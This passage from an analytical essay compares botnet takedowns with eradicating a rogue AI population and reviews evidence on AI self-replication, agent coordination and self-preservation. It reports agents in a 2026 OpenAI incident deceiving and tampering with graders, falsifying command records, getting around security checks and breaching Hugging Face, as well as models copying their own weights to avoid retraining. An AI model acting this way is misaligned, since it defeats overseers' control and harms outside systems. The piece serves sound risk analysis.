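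Half of the tracked infections lasted less than about ten hours, and the average was two days. Since the total stayed stable, several thousand new infections a day must have replaced the ones that ended. In the birth–death model, a removal rate of about 0.5 per day did not reduce the total because the copying rate matched it. Cleaning a device without fixing the vulnerability that let the malware in leaves it open to reinfection, much as a cleared but unguarded node becomes contaminated again in graph searching.

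Mohammed and colleagues also found 83 devices that stayed active throughout their measurements and appeared in the contact lists of 71% of the others. They suggest that removing such devices could seriously disrupt the network. Removing them might stop anyone from sending the network new commands, but the malware could keep spreading because each infected device carries it and searches for new devices to infect.

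### Operators who rebuild

Emotet recovered even though police had disabled the malware on its victims' machines. In January 2021, Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) announced that authorities from eight countries had taken control of the botnet's infrastructure. Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million machines, according to a US Justice Department figure cited by the security company Trend Micro. Police redirected infected machines to police servers, as The Record's *Global Operation Takes Down Part of Emotet, ‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’* reports. They then used the seized servers to send an update that would deactivate the malware, according to Arete's *Good Europol Hunting* (2021). They also arrested at least two people.

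A month later, Trend Micro saw no Emotet activity apart from some leftover detections. But the operators returned that November with new command servers. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* explains that they relied on another criminal group, TrickBot, to help build an initial set of infected machines. The new botnet was small at first, and researchers tracking it thought it would need many months to regain its former size, if it ever did.

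Rebuilding the botnet made financial sense for the group behind Emotet. ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* reports that British investigators found the group had moved $10.5 million to a single cryptocurrency platform over two years and had spent about $500,000 on infrastructure. The investigation had taken nearly two years, so the defenders could not easily repeat it every few months.

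In the extinction models, a population recovers from a surviving copy, whereas Emotet recovered because some of its operators, their software and their business contacts survived. In an AI population, the copies would also be the operators. Removing every copy would therefore remove everything capable of rebuilding the population, but any complete copy that defenders missed could rebuild it.

Lumma, a program that steals passwords and other data, returned within weeks of a takedown in May 2025. Its operators rent it to other criminals, and it had infected more than 394,000 Windows computers, according to Lumu's *Advisory Alert*. SecurityWeek's *Lumma Stealer Malware Returns After Takedown Attempt* reports that Microsoft and police in several countries took down 2,300 domains and seized the control panel. The operators said that the authorities had wiped their central server remotely but not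 seized it, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Lumma infostealer returns after May police crackdown*.

Trend Micro saw the number of its customers' accounts targeted by Lumma dip slightly in May and return to the usual level in June and July. These figures cover attempted attacks on one company's customers, so they show that the operators resumed work but don't measure how many infected computers had been cleaned.

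### Arrests and exposure

Later in 2025, someone published the identities of Lumma's alleged core members. This time Trend Micro reported a marked decline in Lumma's activity, and many customers switched to the rival programs Vidar and StealC. Activity rose again from the week of October 20, after the operators changed how Lumma's command servers worked. The exposure seems to have done more damage than the seizure of Lumma's domains, though not for long. Victims may have gained even less, because customers could steal the same data with other tools. Recorded Future (2025) found that some customers already used several such programs at once, probably in part to protect themselves against takedowns.

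*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) followed three malware operations that authorities targeted in late 2015, using download records from 12 million computers, sampled one day a week for a year. In August, police had arrested one of the operators of Dridex, which steals banking details, and defenders ran a sinkhole against it from October to December. Dridex still used more and more servers until the end of February 2016. The operators may have expected the action and prepared for it, or the sinkhole may have covered the wrong servers.

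A second program, Upatre, had mainly installed Dyre, another program for financial fraud. After Russian police raided and arrested Dyre's operators in November, Upatre's activity fell for about six weeks. In April 2016, it began to spread through a file-hosting site and computer-generated domain names instead of email services. The third, Dorkbot, declined after a seizure in December, but its activity was already so erratic that the seizure may not have been the cause.

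Three cases are too few to show whether arrests work better than other measures. Ife and colleagues also cite a statistical study by Edwards and colleagues, which found that most botnet takedowns had little effect after six weeks and that those involving seizures worked best in the long term.

Removing all of a botnet's operators would still leave the infected machines. Conficker was already declining when police arrested people connected with it in 2011, and Mozi continues to spread without any sign of an operator. A botnet without operators is like the populations in the simplest extinction models, which do not adapt but may still replace their losses. The lack of adaptation helps defenders, because the methods that find the malware today will still find it next year.

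### Six weeks of fewer attacks

The most careful measurements of recovery concern DDoS-for-hire services, which flood websites or home connections with traffic for a fee. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers two waves of seizures. Some of the researchers had worked with the police on the operation.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
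| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time until return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to return | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | 20–40% fewer for at most six weeks | No significant effect |

Nine of the 11 services in the second wave had come back from the first. The first wave had driven out the less committed operators, so the second faced those that were hardest to remove. The same would happen in a rogue AI population if some copies were much harder to find than others. The surviving operators had also adapted. The share of seized domains registered in the United States fell from 88% to 69%, and new sites went online faster, though with so few services the differences in speed could be due to chance.

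A service that returned after 19 hours was offline for less than 1% of the 142 days between the waves. If a service returns 42 hours after each seizure, police would have to seize it every three and a half days to keep it offline half the time. The operator needs only a new domain name to return, which takes less effort than a seizure, and in *FlipIt* too the side whose moves take less effort holds the machine most of the time.

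When the seized services returned under new domains, they drew 80–90% fewer visits than their old domains had. Attacks still recovered, which Vu and colleagues attribute mainly to smaller services setting up. A defender who measured only the seized services would therefore have mistaken a brief dip in attacks for a lasting success. Part of that dip may not have been due to the police, since attacks often decline around Christmas.

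An earlier operation in December 2018 had seized 15 domains. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) reports that one service reappeared on a domain its operators had registered in advance, and within three days it was among the world's million most visited sites. The number of attacks recovered after a few weeks that time as well.

A cheaper measure aimed at customers had a longer-lasting effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning that such attacks were illegal. According to Vu and colleagues, attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended.

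The market still exists. In April 2026, police seized another 53 domains and emailed 75,000 people asking them to stop, according to press reports listed by the security company Aviatrix.

### How far the comparison goes

Cutting off the command servers worked fairly well against Conficker because the infected machines could not plan and kept contacting domain names that the defenders controlled. A copy of a capable AI could notice that it had lost contact and look for another way to reach the other copies, or carry on alone. Seizing servers would therefore probably work less well against an AI population than it has against botnets.

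Botnet operators also have other ways to earn a living. After the first wave of seizures, one DDoS-for-hire operator put the service's source code up for sale and another advertised their programming services. An AI population that expects deletion has no such alternative unless defenders offer it one. Warnings about prison are also unlikely to deter it, although they might deter people from renting computers to it.

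In other respects, botnets are harder to eradicate than AI copies. Malware can run on an old router for years without the owner noticing. AI copies like those that Air and colleagues tested need powerful graphics processors, which are far scarcer than routers and whose owners are more likely to notice somebody else using them. But this doesn't help against copies that are stored but not running.

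The biggest difference may be how hard the defenders try. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some internet providers ignored Conficker because the working group had already ensured that it could no longer receive commands. Providers could have disconnected infected customers until they cleaned their machines, but had little reason to annoy them over a disabled worm. This was short-sighted, since 15% of the addresses infected with a later and more dangerous botnet, GameOver Zeus, also showed signs of Conficker (6% in a stricter, day-by-day comparison). Finland, which has run a system for notifying victims and cleaning machines since 2005, has had consistently low infection rates.

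The other hunts may not have aimed at eradication either. Microsoft's *Disrupting Lumma Stealer* (2025) says the purpose was to slow the criminals down and reduce their profits. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a summary of the DDoS-for-hire study, says the aim is to keep the market from ever feeling stable. So the failure to eradicate these botnets doesn't show that eradication was impossible. Governments facing a dangerous AI would presumably accept far more disruption than they did for Conficker, and might clean machines much faster than 37% a year. But Conficker's operators had stopped resisting before most of the clean-up took place, whereas an AI population might keep resisting throughout.

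## Do present AI agents behave like the evaders in these models?

An AI population would keep resisting only if it could evade its hunters and had a reason to. The evaders in the models copy themselves, hide, coordinate, plan against the defender and want to persist. Experiments and incidents offer some evidence on each trait, but no case described below involved a population that showed all five or survived outside human control.

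### Copying

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 AI systems access to a second machine and told them to copy themselves onto it. Each system had ten tries, and 11 of the 32 produced a separate copy that ran and answered requests. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion.

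These systems did not have to break in anywhere. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, covers more of the process. It scores four skills separately: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, running them on new hardware and staying there. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, usually succeeded within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. They also cite the institute's finding that measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But an AI that often succeeds at each step may still rarely complete them all in sequence.

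In experiments published in May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence, from breaking into a server to starting a working copy on it. The table excludes runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% |
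| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% |

Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed a freely available model instead. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can break in and install a model, but not whether it could get its own weights off its developer's servers.

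A population also needs its copies to make further copies. When Air and colleagues used successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B as the starting point for the next attack, the success rate fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The model gained full control of the target more often on later hops (64%, 94% and 96% of runs), but most failures came afterwards, when it had to transfer the weights and start the new copy. Since the targets also differed from hop to hop, the decline may have little to do with the number of hops. The model also refused 78% of the third-hop runs, and counting those refusals as failures lowers the third-hop success rate to 1.4%.

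At a success rate of 6%, a copy needs about 16 attempts on average to produce one new copy. Successful attempts took between 30 and 60 minutes. If failures take as long, and a copy always has another target ready, it has to survive for 8 to 16 hours to replace itself. Defenders may take longer than that, since Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder.

However, the targets were the deliberately weak servers described earlier. They also stored login details where an intruder could find them, and the instructions told the agent which server to attack. The three-hop chain that took 2 hours and 41 minutes had the same advantages. On the open internet, an agent would first have to find vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors. Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test that step.

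### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

The best evidence on coordination comes from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, and Graber modelled their decision to join it. The two main accounts are a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

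The agents had begun to communicate two months earlier. On May 12, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, agents had used the server to reach the internet, partly by using what they had learned from each other's notes.

On July 7, OpenAI began a run of ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a secret string. The run involved tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. On the evening of July 8, an agent with one of these tasks posted a request for help on the package server, and three hours later 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Eventually, roughly 1,200 agents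 used the server as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate any flag, but they believed a grader would check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of them therefore worked on ways to deceive or tamper with the grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information there about how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one motive allowed per agent:

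| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

They did not have time to review this sorting in detail. The grader did not check how agents obtained the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

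According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrative access across several groups of machines. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

### Division of labour

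The agent that started the board was running short of computing budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced to the newcomer. Other agents became coordinators during the attack.

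The agents also developed rules as they went along. They set up personal mailboxes, named owners for shared tools and let agents veto each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically. These arrangements often worked, but in one case an agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied.

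Some agents took serious risks for the others by running experiments that could crash their own run or make their task impossible, in order to learn how the grader or the test environment worked. Agents recruiting volunteers looked for ones with little budget left, and sometimes pressured them to keep their promises. A small fraction of agents kept to their own tasks, but Wijk and colleagues noticed none of these urging others to do the generally useful research.

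For a few days, the agents came close to the single player that most of the models assume. About 95% of those in the attack were instances of one internal research model, and they often understood messages that seem too terse for an outsider to follow, possibly because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks. But many volunteers believed that they had already failed, so they had little to lose. The agents also did not reproduce, so selection could not favour those that refused to take risks, whereas it might in a population that lasts for months.

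### Eleven days without an alarm

OpenAI controlled the server that stored the agents' conversations, and its staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the server, responders found that someone had taken administrative control of it. They took it offline and replaced it with a clean one.

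The next alert came on July 19, eleven days after the new board opened. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI connected the alert to the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice the signs and to act on them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

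In the search games, a copy is removed once the searcher recognises it. In this incident, the defenders found the activity several times without understanding how serious it was. As with Conficker, the removal rate depended heavily on what people did after detection.

Replacing the server did not end the problem either. The clean server was in place on July 6, and agents were communicating through it two days later. OpenAI explains that some had been trained while the earlier board existed, so their weights retained what they had learned even though the messages were gone. On July 19, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrative control. These leftovers had a similar effect to dormant copies because they let new agents resume what earlier ones had started.

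In the first hours of July 20, responders disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model and its close relatives. On July 29, they found one more version still in use. They had missed it even though OpenAI owned the machines and the models weren't trying to stay hidden. A defender searching other people's machines would have much less reason to trust a report that nothing was left.

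### How hard did the agents try to hide?

The agents tried to deceive the grader much more than they tried to deceive people. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents in their records had successfully falsified the record of some of their own commands. These falsifications were small tests, and the agents said their purpose was to get past the grader. Agents often worked around automatic security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but usually only when a check blocked their next step. They rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by humans. In the clearest examples, agents wrote harmless-sounding descriptions for malicious changes to Hugging Face's code.

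The true share of falsified records is probably higher than 7%, because the automatic search that produced the figure missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the board. Elaborate falsifications were the hardest to recognise, so a second pass with the same method would probably miss the same ones. The box games assume instead that every look has an independent chance of success.

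The investigation was also limited by its reliance on AI agents to read most of the records, which ran to over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say the agents made errors and tended to accept the attackers' point of view, and they cannot rule out that the agents lied. A defender who used AI to search for rogue AI would face the same difficulty.

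The incident is therefore weak evidence of how well a population could hide if it tried. An evader that meant to stay hidden would presumably not use a message board on its opponent's server, but a defender who knew she was facing such an evader would probably not let a test continue after such an alert.

A population that copies itself would also leave different traces. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use and network scanning. Each copy of their largest Qwen model requires a transfer of about 119 gigabytes. But AI companies routinely make transfers this large, and the agents chose different methods from run to run, so a simple detection rule might miss many copies or raise many false alarms. The experiments don't provide a detection rate because nobody was looking for the copies.

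### Planning against a defender

The agents did plan around an opponent, but they misjudged it and spent days trying to defeat a check that the grader never made. It was reasonable to expect the check because, as Graber points out, the published version of ExploitGym includes one. OpenAI's version left it out.

They also tested their beliefs. An agent normally learned nothing about the grader because its run ended when it submitted an answer, so some agents left behind small programs to report to the board when the grader started. After many failures, one program reported the beginning of the command that ran the grader. No agent could have learned this alone, so this is good evidence that a group can study a defender by using up some of its members.

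Other attempts at prediction failed. The agents' machines occasionally reset in waves, and the agents built a system to record when. One agent announced a pattern from very little data, and its forecast was wrong. When Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, one agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered, whereas the evaders in the games would know that the defender had moved.

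The agents of mid-2026 reasoned about a hidden opponent and ran experiments to learn more, but their strategies were far from minimax. A defender could have exploited their mistakes. She would need to be careful about relying on such mistakes for long, because success in the copying experiments rose from 6% to 81% between two versions of Claude released nine months apart.

### Did they want to survive?

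OpenAI's explanation of the incident gives sceptics good grounds to doubt that these agents resemble a rogue population. OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, agents trained to keep trying and messages that led them astray. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. The agents also shared a poorly isolated server, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. In a test after the incident, giving the models the instructions and software of OpenAI's ordinary products reduced their tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold.

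On this reading, the agents wanted to pass a test and took the routes that a lax environment left open. Their willingness to end their own runs supports this reading, because an agent that valued its survival would not volunteer for an experiment that other agents called "permadeath". Agents that hesitated usually worried about wasting their task's budget. The agents also kept running on OpenAI's computers, where the company could switch them off.

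The replies mostly concern whether better security would be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, it would not by itself prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last.

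The accounts of the incident contain evidence for this view. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and continued anyway. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. OpenAI also found that agents cheated and probed forbidden systems more often as training went on, because training sometimes rewarded this. Closing the gaps in one server would not remove these habits.

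Both sides can be right, because an agent can be dangerous without valuing survival. An agent that wants to finish a task may resist shutdown until the task is done, but it has no obvious reason to hide for years afterwards. That would make containment urgent, but eradication easier than against an evader that wanted to persist.

A few experiments have produced behaviour closer to self-preservation. Air and colleagues cite one in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials after its trainers gave it documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without such conditions, it did so in 0.5% of trials. In another, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when put under operational pressure. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025. These results suggest that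 some models will try to persist when they have a reason to, and a population that expected deletion would always have one.

### Putting numbers into the models

Some parts of the copying rate b can now be estimated. At one attempt an hour and a success rate of 33%, Qwen3.6-27B would make eight copies a day if it always had another weak target ready, which is forty times the rate of 0.2 per day used in the earlier examples. If it found only one such target a month, b would be about 0.011 per day, or about a twentieth of the earlier rate. The two estimates differ only in how often a copy finds a suitable machine, which the experiments did not measure.

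The removal rate d is even less certain. A median detection time of ten days would correspond to about 0.07 per day if detection were equally likely at every moment and removal followed at once. But the ten-day median comes from ordinary intrusions into companies, and the machines a copy used might belong to people who never check for intrusions. The eleven days in the July incident are a single observation, compatible at a constant rate with an average wait of anything from three days to more than a year.

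The incident does suggest how far one discovery can lead to others. Once investigators had the message board, they could trace well over 95% of its relevant activity to agents in their records. Under the formula for linked copies, nearly the whole population would then form one group, and eradicating it would take little longer than finding its first member. The estimate applies only to agents that talk openly in one place. A population that separated its copies into cells might give the defender almost no links to follow.

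The most important quantities for a strategic population are still unknown. None of this evidence measures the detection rate of a dormant copy, so nobody can calculate how long eradication would take. The evidence also doesn't show how much copying raises the risk of exposure when defenders are looking, which we would need to know to estimate how fast a careful population would grow. Nor does it show how much an agent would give up to avoid deletion, so the penalties in the inspection games remain guesses.
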